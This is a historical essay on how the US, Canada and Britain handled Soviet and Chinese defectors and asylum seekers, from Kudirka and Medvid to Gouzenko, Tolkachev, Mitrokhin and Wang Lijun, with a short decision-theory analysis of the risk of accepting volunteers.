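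The Supreme Court of Soviet Lithuania tried Kudirka from 17 to 20 May 1971. A Chronicle of Current Events, an underground bulletin by Soviet dissidents, gives the charge as betrayal of the motherland and mentions no charge over the 3,000 rubles. Kudirka refused a defence lawyer, saying that an honourable one would only harm himself and a dishonourable one would act as a second prosecutor. He pleaded not guilty because his motherland was Lithuania, which he had not betrayed, and he spoke for more than four hours about the deportations and killings he had seen as a boy. He turned down an offer from KGB officers to reduce the charge to illegally crossing the border if he blamed Lithuanian nationalism for his crime. The prosecutor asked for fifteen years, and the court sentenced Kudirka to ten and confiscated his property.

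The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Justice*, published in November 1985, reported that his friends were delighted because they had thought he might be shot. He served three years and nine months. The Soviets pardoned him late in 1974, ostensibly because his mother had turned out to be an American citizen, and let him leave for the United States. Her citizenship probably let them release him without conceding anything about the treason charge.

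### Was the return legal?

Mann drew no formal conclusion about fault, but Goldie (1972), a professor at the Naval War College, treated the handover as illegal in *Legal Aspects of the Refusal of Asylum by U.S. Coast Guard*. His first argument was that no state may use police power on another's territory without permission. Kudirka's captors had used force on an American government ship a mile from Massachusetts. In 1958, when some thirty Soviet crewmen chased an Estonian named Erich Teayn ashore in the Shetland Islands, the local police kept them away from him, and Britain told Moscow that seizing him would have been a flagrant violation of international law. In 1954, British police had boarded a ship in the Pool of London to remove Klimowicz, a would-be defector whom the Soviets had secretly taken aboard.

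The obvious objection is that Eustis let them do it. In one of Goldie's own examples, an Indian revolutionary called Savarkar escaped from a British liner in Marseilles in 1910, and a French port policeman caught him and gave him back to his guards. France demanded his return, but an international tribunal ruled that Britain could keep him because it had used neither force nor fraud to get him from the French. By that reasoning, the United States would have had a weak claim to get Kudirka back from Moscow. Goldie answered that an officer's consent cannot authorise what American law forbids, so any excessive force was still illegal and Eustis had merely abetted it.

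Goldie's other ground was non-refoulement. He argued that Popov's accusation of theft did not remove that protection, because a receiving state needs serious reasons to believe such a charge and nothing supported this one. The Soviets had likewise accused Petrov, an intelligence officer who defected to Australia, of stealing a football club's funds. Mann thought the Convention implied a duty to make reasonable inquiries before returning anyone, but nobody in Boston made any.

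Goldie also criticised the State Department's advice that the Coast Guard could rescue Kudirka from the water as a sailor in distress. This avoided the word "asylum" but would have weakened the Americans' case for keeping him after the rescue. If Kudirka was simply a rescued Soviet sailor, his captain had good reason to ask for him back, and the Soviet ship had a larger sick bay and attendants who could talk to him easily.

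Both men recommended that officers keep the person first and decide later. Goldie wanted any American official in US territory or on the high seas to be able to grant provisional asylum on the spot, with a hearing afterwards at which the origin state could make its case. This would also protect the officer, because there would be no point in pressuring someone who couldn't make the final decision. The US Navy had done much the same in 1894, when the USS *Bennington* took in 17 people fleeing a revolution in El Salvador. The new government demanded them as common criminals, but the captain refused to surrender them without orders from Washington. President Cleveland had those still aboard taken to San Francisco, where a judge released all but one because their alleged crimes were political. Cleveland then freed the last man, because the extradition request did not cover the crime for which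 the judge had held him.

The Navy rule that followed that case told officers to refuse asylum except in extreme circumstances, such as when a mob was chasing someone. Goldie considered the rule invalid by 1970 because it conflicted with the refugee treaty. The Coast Guard had no equivalent rule.

### Hold, report and wait

Nixon told the State Department to coordinate a response that would reach "every echelon" of government that might meet an asylum seeker, according to *Behind the Paper Curtain*. The department then sent procedures to the Coast Guard and to other agencies that had never dealt with defectors. Mann's advice to commanders gives the general idea:

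1. Grant the person temporary asylum and keep them in American custody.
2. Find out as much as possible, quickly, about why they are asking and whether they are genuine.
3. Report everything to superiors by the fastest means available.
4. Keep the person until orders arrive.

Under such a rule, Eustis could have sailed for New Bedford and left the decision to Washington without having to persuade anyone that Kudirka was sincere.

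Embassies had a different rule from ships because they could not carry a defector away. Early in 1984, after East Germans had entered the US embassy in East Berlin and refused to leave until they could emigrate, officials in Washington wrote new instructions for posts in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The State Department's *Draft Telegram From the Department of State* (1984) allowed temporary refuge, but not asylum, and only in exceptional cases where someone's life or safety was in danger. Staff were to try to persuade everyone else to leave within two hours. If that failed, they had to keep trying without encouraging a longer stay, and report to Washington on the case, including the person's mental state and whether the press knew. An ambassador could eject someone who was violent and threatened the staff. Only Washington, normally the under secretary for political affairs, could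 decide to eject anyone else. Secretary of State George Shultz approved the text, but the department's historians found no copy that was actually sent, so it is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what embassies did.

The U.S. State Department's secret guidance of 2009 refers embassies to 2 FAM 227 in the department's Foreign Affairs Manual and sets out two levels of danger. An embassy should shelter someone who faces immediate and exceptionally grave physical danger, meaning possible death or serious injury. If the danger is less serious but still imminent, the embassy may decide whether to shelter them, considering their intelligence value among other factors. It can never shelter people who simply want to emigrate or evade local criminal law. An accusation like Popov's could therefore give an embassy a reason to refuse.

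Staff must also tell everyone who asks for refuge that the embassy cannot guarantee safe passage out of the country, safety inside it, or entry to the United States, and that staying may make things worse for them. This warning is honest but likely to deter some people who are in real danger. Two other rules guard against a repeat of 1970. Embassies must report most refusals to Washington, as well as grants, and they cannot end someone's refuge without Washington's permission, although the person is free to leave.

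### Miroslav Medvid's first night ashore

These rules gave most protection to a person who reached American soil, as Miroslav Medvid did on 24 October 1985. He was a 25-year-old electrician on the *Marshal Konev*, a Soviet freighter that had anchored in the Mississippi near New Orleans to collect grain. At about 7 pm he swam ashore and ran up to two jewellers in a shopping centre car park. When one of them, Joseph Wyman, asked if he was Russian, Medvid struck his chest and said "Ukrainian, Ukrainian!"

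Wyman's nephew drove him to the New Orleans police, who could not understand him and passed him to the harbour police, who could not either. They called the Border Patrol, part of the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), and two agents came, Ernest Spurlock and Joseph Bashaw. A harbour policeman casually mentioned to them that the man might want to defect, according to police reports reprinted in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Miroslav Medvid Incident* (1987).

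The agents interviewed him for about an hour by telephone through Irene Padoch, a Ukrainian interpreter in New York. She and Spurlock later gave incompatible accounts. *The Miroslav Medvid Incident* (1986), by the Senate Subcommittee on Immigration and Refugee Policy, includes both. Padoch testified that Medvid wanted "to live in the honest country", and that when she asked whether he wanted political asylum he said yes without hesitation. Spurlock testified that he asked two or three times and always got the answer, "No; I do not want to go back to the ship." Newspapers reported a third version, in which Medvid took "asylum" to mean a mental hospital, but Padoch denied saying this.

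The subcommittee concluded that it was unclear whether Medvid had asked for asylum. But INS procedures required agents to contact their superiors and the State Department about anyone from a communist country who even appeared to be a potential asylum seeker. Even if Spurlock's account is right, the agents had enough information to do so. He wrote on the arrest form that Medvid had jumped ship "for political and moral reasons", though he said Padoch had suggested the words. Neither agent knew of the procedures, and both said they would not have thought the procedures covered Medvid anyway. They treated him as an ordinary deserter and called the ship's agent to take him back.

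On the way to the launch, Medvid nodded towards the ship and drew his finger across his throat. When the launch reached the *Konev*, he argued with a Soviet officer, jumped into the river and swam for the bank, where the officer tackled him. Soviet sailors carried him aboard with his hands bound, a little over three hours after the Border Patrol had picked him up. The rule that Washington introduced after the Kudirka case failed because the people who had to apply it had not heard of it, and because it relied on them to recognise a request for asylum.

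### The second interviews

The Border Patrol's headquarters in New Orleans learned of the forcible return at about 2 pm the next day, and this time word reached Washington within the hour. The Coast Guard and Customs moved to hold the ship. Agents who boarded it found Medvid asleep in the infirmary, sedated and loosely tied to the bed, with a bandaged arm. The captain said Medvid had cut his own wrist.

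American diplomats spent three days negotiating to interview Medvid somewhere else. The Commission reprinted talking points officials had prepared for a call to a senior Soviet representative, apparently Dobrynin. In them, the officials proposed taking Medvid off the ship for "medical reasons" and promised not to exploit the case publicly if he stayed. They also warned that if the Soviets did not produce him by noon the next day, the Americans would remove him themselves and stop any Soviet vessel that tried to smuggle him out.

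On the afternoon of 28 October the Soviets let Medvid go to a Coast Guard ship, the *Salvia*. With four Soviets in the room, Louis Sell of the State Department told him that he could stay in the United States and leave with the Americans immediately. Medvid slowly finished a glass of iced water, then said that there were many places in the world, but home was best. He had been ill during the interview, and officials in Washington found his answer too ambiguous to accept. They ordered Sell to take him to a naval base for the night. The Soviets protested, but agreed to come along when Sell appeared with eight Border Patrol officers carrying nightsticks.

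At the base an Air Force psychiatrist, William Hunt, spent six to eight hours with Medvid. Medvid watched television until Sell unplugged it. The next day he again said he wanted to go home, and he signed a statement saying so after negotiating changes to the wording. At about 6 pm he walked up the gangplank of the *Konev*.

### Did he change his mind?

The case that Medvid chose freely rests on his consistent statements. He told Sell that he wanted to go home at their first meeting on 26 October, and became more insistent over the next three days. Hunt found him competent, saw no sign of drugs or inner conflict, and thought he had originally jumped on impulse. Critics complained that the doctors took no blood or urine samples. Hunt replied that a clinical examination was the better test, because levels of such drugs in blood or urine are a poor guide to their effect on a patient. Medvid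 had also watched the Americans overrule the Soviets several times, and Sell said he was sometimes alone with Medvid and never heard a different story.

Ross Lavroff, the State Department's interpreter, drew the opposite conclusion. In an affidavit for the Commission, he said Medvid had winked at him several times, which he took to mean that the interviews were "just a game". Medvid kept saying he wanted to see his mama and papa again. Lavroff was convinced Medvid wanted to stay but feared for his family, and he thought Sell and the others felt the same. A wink is weak evidence, but Lavroff was with Medvid nearly the whole time and had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer.

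The subcommittee accepted that the Soviets had probably threatened Medvid's family. It still called the interviews conclusive, reasoning that threats alone would not have stopped him from making a rational decision. But someone may rationally give in to a threat against his parents, so Hunt's examination could show that Medvid understood his choices but not that he was free to make them. Although the Americans controlled the ship and the naval base, they could not protect his parents in Ukraine.

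Kudirka told a congressional hearing in November 1985 how this worked. In prison he had met defectors who went home because Soviet officials threatened their families. Another, Viktor Shchibalkin, returned from Spain after diplomats showed him pleading letters from his mother and promised that nobody would prosecute him. Police arrested him at the airport. He was sentenced to ten years and never saw her. This testimony and Medvid's second leap into the river make coercion the more likely explanation, although nobody produced direct evidence of a threat.

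The Americans were not necessarily wrong to return Medvid. Lavroff himself agreed that they had no valid basis for holding a competent man who repeatedly asked to leave, and holding him might have endangered the people he was trying to protect. The stronger criticism is that they let Soviet officials attend the formal interviews. INS procedures barred such officials from talking to an asylum applicant until the agency had finished processing the claim. The State Department argued that those procedures did not apply because Medvid was already in Soviet custody, and that it needed similar access to Americans detained in the Soviet Union. In a formal interview without the Soviets, Medvid could at least have described any threat to his family, though the interview would not have removed it.

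By then Medvid had been in Soviet custody for more than three days. The best chance to learn what he wanted had been on the first night, before anyone could threaten him, but the Border Patrol arranged his return that night instead.

### The summit and the subpoena

President Reagan was due to meet the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva that November, and critics suspected that the administration had sacrificed Medvid to protect the summit. Rozanne Ridgway, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, testified that her group never discussed the summit during the case. Her testimony is hard to take literally, because the talking points stated a wish to avoid any wider effect on relations, "particularly at this critical juncture". But they also included a threat to take Medvid off the ship by force, which makes appeasement seem less likely. The Commission on Security and Cooperation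 in Europe, whose investigators conducted more than 200 interviews, found no deal to return him and suggested that the approaching summit may have made officials more thorough. Its evidence for that last point is in a classified section, so outsiders cannot assess it.

The first return had nothing to do with the Geneva summit, because Spurlock and Bashaw consulted nobody. The officials who did have the summit to protect worked much harder to interview Medvid than Ellis, who had fishing talks to protect, had worked to help Kudirka.

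Some senators still wanted to hear from Medvid. On 8 November the Senate Agriculture Committee, under Jesse Helms, issued a subpoena ordering him to appear, and an aide tried to deliver it to the ship's captain the next day, according to *The Medvid Incident* (Rosenthal, 1985). Reagan reportedly agreed that taking the matter further was undesirable. The Justice Department had the power to stop Medvid from leaving, but it later argued that the Senate had to enforce its own subpoenas through the courts. That required a resolution, which the Senate never passed. The *Konev* had left by 18 November, the day before the summit opened. *It's Time for a Senate Probe of U.S. Handling of Political Asylum* (Geran, 1985) reported with approval that 57 senators proposed a special panel in December to investigate.

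The INS disciplined its two agents and reviewed its rules. Its task force called the existing procedures fundamentally sound and said they should have prevented the trouble if the agents had followed them. The Senate Subcommittee on Immigration and Refugee Policy doubted this because both agents insisted that Medvid had not asked for asylum, and a procedure for asylum seekers would not have helped a man they did not recognise as one. The INS fixed this in May 1986 by requiring its officers to report to headquarters before making any Soviet citizen leave the country, whether or not the person had asked to stay.

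## Valuable sources first refused and later accepted: Gouzenko, Tolkachev and Mitrokhin

It is hard to say whether the United States lost any intelligence by returning Kudirka and Medvid, since nobody asked Kudirka what he knew as a Soviet radio operator and Medvid was a ship's electrician. The potential loss is easier to judge for Igor Gouzenko, Adolf Tolkachev and Vasili Mitrokhin, because officials turned all three away before the same government or an ally accepted them. Gouzenko exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Tolkachev gave the CIA technical details of Soviet fighter radars and missiles, and Mitrokhin brought out notes from the KGB's foreign intelligence archive.

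### Gouzenko in Ottawa, September 1945

Gouzenko was a cipher clerk for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. He enciphered messages for its local chief, Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, who ran a string of agents in Canada. In September 1944 Moscow told Gouzenko to come home, years ahead of schedule. His superior arranged a delay, but Gouzenko feared prison or death if he went back. On 5 September 1945, the day before he had to hand over to his successor, he walked out for good. Bradburn, in *‘It’s war. It’s Russia’*, puts his haul at 250 sheets of classified paper, most of which he had probably carried home over several weeks.

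Gouzenko went first to a newspaper, the *Ottawa Journal*, partly because he thought Soviet agents might have infiltrated the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The night editor remembered a man "as white as a sheet" who said that it was war and it was Russia. The Second World War had ended three days earlier with the Soviet Union on the winning side, so the editor did not understand him and sent him to the police, whose offices had closed. The next morning Gouzenko returned with his pregnant wife and small son and waited two hours for the justice minister, who did not see them.

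Norman Robertson, the senior official at the Department of External Affairs, heard of the visit and told the prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King. King wrote in his diary that the news was "like a bomb on top of everything". He knew a man from the Soviet embassy had documents to hand over and expected to die if Canada deported him. Robertson also told him the papers were supposed to show Soviet spies around Edward Stettinius, until recently the US secretary of state. According to Spartacus Educational's *Igor Gouzenko*, Robertson thought the information might be very important to the Americans and the British.

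Before anyone in his government had read any of Gouzenko's documents, King decided not to take him in. The archivist Daniel German, in *Igor Gouzenko and the Start of the Cold War*, found King's reasons in a personal note kept with his diary. King thought that a defector would cause too many problems and that the talk of a Soviet spy service in Canada was no doubt overblown. He also doubted Gouzenko's motives, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Igor Sergeievich Gouzenko*. When officials warned him that Gouzenko might kill himself, King ordered a security man to watch the flat. If Gouzenko killed himself, the local police were to deal with it and the government was to secure the documents.

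The Gouzenkos kept trying. A *Journal* reporter listened to the story and decided that Gouzenko was paranoid. At the Crown attorney's office, they applied to become Canadian citizens. A clerk noticed how anxious Gouzenko was and started a round of telephone calls, which ended with John Leopold, the RCMP's assistant chief of intelligence, agreeing to see him the next day.

That evening someone from the Soviet embassy pounded on their door, and the family hid in a neighbour's flat. Shortly before midnight four men from the embassy broke the lock on the Gouzenkos' flat and searched it. Their leader, Vitali Pavlov, was officially a second secretary but ran the Canadian branch of the NKVD, the Soviet security service. *The Report of the Royal Commission* (Taschereau and Kellock, 1946) records Gouzenko's testimony that Pavlov had his own Canadian spy network, larger and much older than Zabotin's.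 When the Ottawa police arrived, the four men claimed to have permission to be there, but had trouble explaining the broken lock. An RCMP officer, Cecil Bayfield, witnessed the burglary from the park across the street. He was presumably there because of King's order, which was a precaution to get the documents.

The break-in persuaded officials that there might be something in Gouzenko's claims. Moscow could in theory have staged it as a provocation, but only by exposing its own security chief to the local police. The break-in also weakened King's diplomatic argument, since the Soviets had now given offence themselves, on Canadian soil. It was not the only cause of the reversal, because Leopold had already agreed to the interview. But it made the RCMP take Gouzenko more seriously when the police brought him in the next morning, and his documents then convinced them.

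The Soviet embassy then accused Gouzenko of stealing money and demanded that Canada arrest him for deportation, much as Popov would accuse Kudirka 25 years later. Canada refused, but its lawyers did consider whether it could legally comply. The *Memorandum for the Deputy Minister* (1945), dated 25 September, addresses External Affairs' question of whether Canada could lawfully seize the Gouzenkos and give them to the embassy without trial. Gouzenko had by then been in protective custody for 18 days, so External Affairs may only have wanted grounds for its reply to the Soviets. The Refugee Convention, which would have forbidden such a return, was not adopted until 1951.

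Gouzenko was valuable mainly because he could identify spies. His documents and testimony implicated Fred Rose, a sitting member of parliament, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on atomic research in Canada. Canada arrested 39 people and convicted 18. The leaked secrets were mostly minor. *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help* (Molinaro 2017) finds that officials at the time thought the leaks, apart from May's, posed little threat, and were more alarmed by how far into government the Soviets had got.

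King still worried about Moscow after accepting Gouzenko, and he kept the affair from the public to protect coming talks on the control of nuclear weapons. It stayed secret for five months, until the American broadcaster Drew Pearson revealed it in February 1946. Molinaro argues that British officials probably leaked it to Pearson, partly to draw attention away from May. Moscow had known from the start through Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside British intelligence. Still, for those five months Canada had both its defector and tolerable relations with the Soviet Union, which King had assumed was impossible when he first refused Gouzenko.

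### Tolkachev in Moscow, 1977–78

Adolf Tolkachev was a walk-in but not a defector, because he offered to spy from his desk in Moscow and never left. The CIA therefore refused him contact rather than shelter, though it later offered to smuggle his family out. Like King, it had to decide whether to run a risk for a stranger who might be lying. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) is the CIA's own history of the case, written from its operational files. Royden, a retired senior counterintelligence officer, is forgiving towards headquarters but gives its reasons for each refusal.

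In January 1977 Tolkachev, a middle-aged Russian, approached a driver at a Moscow petrol station, asked if he was American, and dropped a folded note on the car seat. The driver happened to be the CIA's chief in Moscow. In the note, Tolkachev asked for a confidential talk with an "appropriate American official" and enclosed sketches of two possible meeting places, but he did not give his name or job or say what he had to offer.

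CIA headquarters decided not to answer. It had no way of identifying the man and no sign that he knew any secrets. The KGB also regularly sent the CIA "dangles", volunteers it secretly controlled, to find out which Americans were intelligence officers, get them expelled and learn how they worked. The Moscow office had several operations planned for the coming months that a trap could spoil. Cyrus Vance, the incoming secretary of state, would soon be visiting, and the new Carter administration did not want an incident.

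Tolkachev tried again on 3 February, and again two weeks later. In the third note he wrote that he understood the fear of a provocation. He described himself as an engineer in a "closed enterprise" and said he had left out details because he did not know who would handle his letters. By now the CIA chief was impressed and asked headquarters for permission to reply. He would only have to park his car in a particular spot so that the man could pass him a fuller letter. Headquarters refused. If the KGB had sent the man, it would have learned from the signal that the driver was either a CIA officer or in touch with one. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him.

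In December Tolkachev approached a man who had come to a market in a car with American plates and begged him to deliver a letter. This time he enclosed two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Gardner Hathaway, the new chief, pressed for a meeting, and headquarters agreed provisionally but changed its mind in January 1978. The Soviets had expelled an American official a week earlier, and the CIA had had to send two case officers home the year before. A volunteer's information apparently had to be capable of doing "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, and CIA analysts found the two pages very interesting but unlikely to do that.

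The Americans had a reason to reject Tolkachev for offering too little. The KGB could safely give a dangle some real but minor secrets, but would hesitate to release seriously damaging ones, so a volunteer who brought those was probably genuine. But a genuine volunteer also has good reason to hold back his best material until he trusts the people receiving it. Tolkachev called this a "vicious circle" in his next note, on 16 February 1978. He was afraid to write down who he was, and the Americans were afraid to contact him unless he did.

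Tolkachev also gave his telephone number except for the last two digits, which he would display at a bus stop on two pieces of plywood. Hathaway's wife drove past and wrote them down. Headquarters now agreed to contact him, since it had more of his material and a way to identify him. That same month, the Pentagon had also happened to tell the CIA that it was very interested in Soviet aircraft electronics and weapons control systems, the subject of the pages Tolkachev had sent in December.

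A CIA officer phoned the flat twice, but Tolkachev's wife answered and the officer had to hang up. Tolkachev, who did not know about the calls, approached Hathaway on 1 March with 11 more pages and his full name, address and employer. He warned that he would give up if he got no answer this time. The officer reached him by telephone on 5 March. By then Tolkachev had made seven approaches in 14 months.

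Even then headquarters would not risk a meeting. Instead, the CIA left Tolkachev a package, hidden in a workman's dirty mitten, with instructions for sending letters in invisible writing. His three letters contained enough information about new radars and weapons-aiming systems to convince senior managers that he was genuine. An officer finally met him on New Year's Day 1979, and Tolkachev brought 91 pages of notes.

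The CIA's history measures Tolkachev's worth mainly by what his readers in the US government wrote about him. In March 1979 a senior military recipient called his documents on new weapons systems "of incalculable value" and noted that his information agreed with photographs and intercepted communications. Military officials at a CIA seminar that May estimated that he had saved them up to five years of research and development. By December the US Air Force had completely reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its latest fighters. According to a 1980 CIA memorandum, even if the Soviets discovered the spying, they would need eight to ten years to replace the technology he had compromised.

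Most of these are estimates by people who had reason to praise a source they were using, but the Air Force's decision is stronger evidence because it meant changing an expensive programme. The CIA also paid Tolkachev a salary equal to the US president's for 1979 and more for each later year. The KGB arrested him in 1985, and the Soviets executed him the next year. Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer, betrayed him. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, also gave Tolkachev's name to the KGB.

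### Mitrokhin in the Baltic states, 1992

Vasili Mitrokhin did most of his spying before any Western service had heard of him. The KGB moved him to its foreign intelligence archive in 1956, after some unsuccessful postings abroad. In 1972 it put him in charge of moving some 300,000 files to a new headquarters outside Moscow, and for the next 12 years he took notes on them and smuggled the notes out in his jacket, shoes and socks. He wanted to destroy the KGB by publishing the notes, according to *The Spy in the Archive* (Ericson 2025), a review in the CIA's journal of Gordon Corera's book about him.

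On 24 March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up, Mitrokhin walked into the British embassy in one of the Baltic capitals. *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000), by the British parliamentarians on the Intelligence and Security Committee, draws on what the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) told the foreign secretary that May. The embassy staff thought he was serious and asked him to come back. When he returned on 9 April, he gave a waiting MI6 team more than 2,000 closely typed pages in ten envelopes. One volume listed hundreds of KGB agents and contacts in the United States by codename, usually with enough detail to identify them. He said he had already offered the documents to the Americans, without success.

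Nobody seriously disputes that refusal, but accounts of what happened at the American embassy differ:

- In Spartacus Educational's *Vasili Mitrokhin*, CIA officers in Riga, the Latvian capital, were struggling with hundreds of Russians trying to leave. They reasoned that he was only a librarian and that his handwritten papers were probably fakes, and told him to return later.
- In the version of the Observer Research Foundation (2005), an Indian think tank, the officers consulted Washington and suspected a hoax or a Russian plant.
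- Rayfield, in *Operation Duffel Bag*, has the Americans show him the door without a hearing.

If the officers gave Mitrokhin no hearing, they would have had little to consult Washington about, so at least one of these accounts is wrong. The British report doesn't settle the matter, because the government deleted some text straight after Mitrokhin's remark about the Americans. If the librarian story is true, the officers misjudged his value as well as his honesty, because an archivist could read about everyone's cases, while a KGB officer normally knew only his own.

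The report also doesn't name the city where the British met him. Shepherd Express' *The Spy in the Archives* says he went on from Latvia to the British embassy in Lithuania, while other accounts imply that he approached the British in Riga. The dates are better established. The Independent's *Espionage*, written in the week after his story became public in 1999, put his first contact with MI6 in the autumn of 1992 and suggested that the service had acted without telling the foreign secretary. The committee's chronology contradicts both claims, since it shows that Douglas Hurd, then foreign secretary, knew by 1 May and approved the family's escape in October. Rayfield puts the escape two years after the first contact, but StrategyPage's *Book Review* says the family left from the Lithuanian port of Klaipeda on 7 November 1992, which fits the committee's account.

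The British took a much smaller risk with Mitrokhin than the CIA would have taken with Tolkachev in 1977. They met him in a newly independent country where the Russians could no longer arrest or expel foreign diplomats, and at first they offered him only a second appointment. The CIA's officers in the Baltic states were equally safe from the KGB, so the best argument for ignoring Tolkachev was much weaker in Mitrokhin's case.

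The FBI called Mitrokhin's material the most detailed and extensive counterintelligence it had ever received, and the CIA called it the biggest counterintelligence "bonanza" of the postwar period. Ericson says the notes started or revived American investigations of several spies, including George Trofimoff, a colonel in the Army Reserve, and Robert Lipka, formerly of the National Security Agency. But there were more leads than anyone could follow. Engelsberg Ideas' *How Mitrokhin waged war from the archives*, by a former chief historian of the British Foreign Office, notes that British investigators neglected one of them, the long-serving Soviet agent Melita Norwood. Publication had little effect in Russia, where Mitrokhin had most wanted it.

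Ericson, a CIA officer writing under a pen name, calls the American refusal an "unforced error" and finds it almost inexplicable, because the CIA was then hunting for a Soviet spy in its own ranks, who turned out to be Ames. The criticism is fair, since officers looking for a traitor should have wanted to hear from a KGB archivist, but it overstates what they lost. Mitrokhin's notes stopped in 1984 and Ames volunteered to the KGB in 1985, so the notes could not have exposed him. MI6 also later shared much of the material with the Americans.

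### The two errors

An intelligence service can accept a false defector or refuse a real one. Officials tend to fear the first error more, partly because it is easier to see, while a wrong refusal usually stays secret. If the CIA had met Tolkachev and he had been a plant, the Soviets would have expelled a CIA officer, and officials in Washington would have known who proposed the meeting.

Sometimes a service can't tell whether a defector is genuine even after accepting him. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB security officer, defected to the United States in August 1985 and gave information that led the Americans to Howard. Three months later he went back to the Soviet Union, and American officials argued over whether he had ever been a genuine defector. Royden judges that the evidence since then strongly suggests he was.

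Refusing volunteers can be reasonable even when most of them are genuine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 7 in 10 volunteers are genuine, that accepting a genuine one gains the service 10 points on average, and that accepting a false one loses it 40, because the service loses officers and exposes its methods. Accepting every volunteer would then lose the service an average of 5 points per volunteer.

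| | Genuine (70%) | False (30%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for accepting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the service does better by refusing everyone, even though 70 per cent of them are genuine. In general, if *p* is the chance that a volunteer is genuine, *G* the gain from a genuine one and *L* the loss from a false one, accepting is better than refusing only when *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). Here that is 40/50, so the service would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that a volunteer is genuine.

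Good documents can make a volunteer likely enough to be genuine to be worth accepting. Suppose 60 per cent of genuine volunteers can bring them, but only 10 per cent of false ones, because the state sending them is reluctant to give away real secrets. Of 100 volunteers, 42 genuine and 3 false ones then arrive with good documents. Each of these 45 is 93 per cent likely to be genuine, and accepting one gains nearly 7 points on average. Only 28 of the other 55 are genuine, so a volunteer without good documents now looks less trustworthy than before. A service that learns to rely on documents will therefore become more suspicious of people who have none, including honest people who never had access to any.

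The service can also limit the harm from a mistake. If starting with a hidden package instead of a meeting reduces the loss from a false volunteer from 40 points to 15, accepting gains 2.5 points on average even without documents. CIA headquarters did something similar in August 1978, when it sent Tolkachev the mitten.

An average gain of 10 can also hide very uneven cases. If 99 of 100 genuine volunteers are worth 1 point each and the last is worth 901, the average is still 10. A service that refuses them all will lose little each time until it turns away someone like Tolkachev. The first refusal, in January 1977, may still have been reasonable despite his later value, because headquarters had only an anonymous note. The refusal of January 1978 is harder to defend, because headquarters then had a sample of his work that its own analysts found very interesting.

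The zeros in the bottom row cover only the service's own interests, not what happens to the would-be defector, who may face prison or execution if sent back. Non-refoulement exists because states tend to ignore that danger.

### What changed the answer

All three men kept trying after they were refused, but persistence is poor evidence of honesty, because the KGB could send a fake defector back repeatedly. Tolkachev's persistence impressed the CIA's station chief in Moscow but not headquarters. Persistence mattered more because it gave circumstances time to change. The Soviets broke into Gouzenko's flat while he was still seeking help. During the months when Tolkachev kept approaching the CIA, a new station chief arrived in Moscow and the Pentagon asked for the information Tolkachev was offering.

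Documents were a better test of whether a source was genuine than his manner, because officials could compare them with what they already knew, as the Pentagon did with Tolkachev's. This worked only if someone read them. Gouzenko was carrying his documents when a newspaper reporter decided he was deluded, and King turned him down without seeing them.

After the Americans refused Mitrokhin's archive, a second country, Britain, accepted it, which limited the harm the refusal did to the United States. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, also had to try more than one country. In 1960 he gave letters for Western intelligence to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian businessman before another Briton, Greville Wynne, opened a channel to both the CIA and the British. Gouzenko could ask only Canada, but from the first morning, part of Robertson's case to King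 was that Gouzenko's papers might be important to Britain and the United States.

These three cases probably make refusal look easier to reverse than it is, because a volunteer who gave up after his third note would not appear in any CIA history. Tolkachev was ready to stop after his seventh note. He could go home between attempts, to a flat 400 metres from the American embassy. Kudirka had no documents and no other country to ask, and he could not try again once the Soviets had him back.

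## Wang Lijun at the US consulate in Chengdu, February 2012

Wang Lijun had far more to offer than Kudirka. Until a few days earlier he had run the police in Chongqing, a very large city in south-western China. He brought documents to the US consulate in Chengdu and accused the wife of one of the country's most powerful politicians of murder. Unlike Kudirka, he could also surrender to a central government that was not on the same side as the people chasing him. The Americans sheltered him for about 33 hours, and then he walked out into Beijing's custody.

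Most of what outsiders know about Wang's time in the consulate comes from sources with their own interests to protect. American officials spoke to reporters anonymously. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, defended her department in a talk and a memoir. The Chinese government published its version when it tried Wang for defection.

### The police chief and his patron

Bo Xilai was the Communist Party secretary of Chongqing, the most powerful post in the city, and one of the 25 members of the party's Politburo. He seemed likely to join its nine-member Standing Committee, which ran the country. Wang led Bo's campaign against organised crime and became nationally famous for it. The New York Times report *Frenzied Hours for U.S. on Fate of a China Insider* (Myers and Landler, 2012) describes Wang's reputation in Chongqing for ruthless and arbitrary law enforcement.

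In November 2011, Neil Heywood, a British businessman who had helped Bo's son get into the elite English school Harrow, died in a Chongqing hotel. A Chinese court later convicted Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, of murdering him. Wang apparently covered up her involvement at first and then fell out with her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former police chief in China gets 15-year sentence in scandal* (2012). On 28 January 2012, he told Bo that Gu was a suspect. Bo slapped Wang in the face, according to the official Chinese account.

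The Los Angeles Times' *Leaked video sheds light on controversial U.S. asylum bid in China* translates part of a recording that purports to be a briefing for Chongqing party officials. People familiar with the case thought it was genuine. The speaker said that the city's leaders had stripped Wang of his party post in the police on 1 February without asking the ministry in Beijing that oversees the police. The next day Wang also lost his job as police chief, though he remained a vice mayor. *Details of the trials of Wang Lijun* (2012), a summary of the case against him by the state news agency Xinhua, adds that three of his close staff were illegally investigated and that he felt he was in danger.

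Wang escaped on 6 February. According to the South China Morning Post's *The rise and fall of Chongqing police chief Wang Lijun*, he left his mobile phone in a hospital to fool the people following him and disguised himself as an old woman. He then drove to Chengdu, about 300 kilometres away in neighbouring Sichuan.

### Thirty-three hours

Wang entered the consulate at 2:31 pm and left at 11:35 pm the following day, according to Xinhua. American accounts of how long he stayed range from 24 to 36 hours. The times in the leaked briefing are within three minutes of Xinhua's, but both presumably come from the same security officials.

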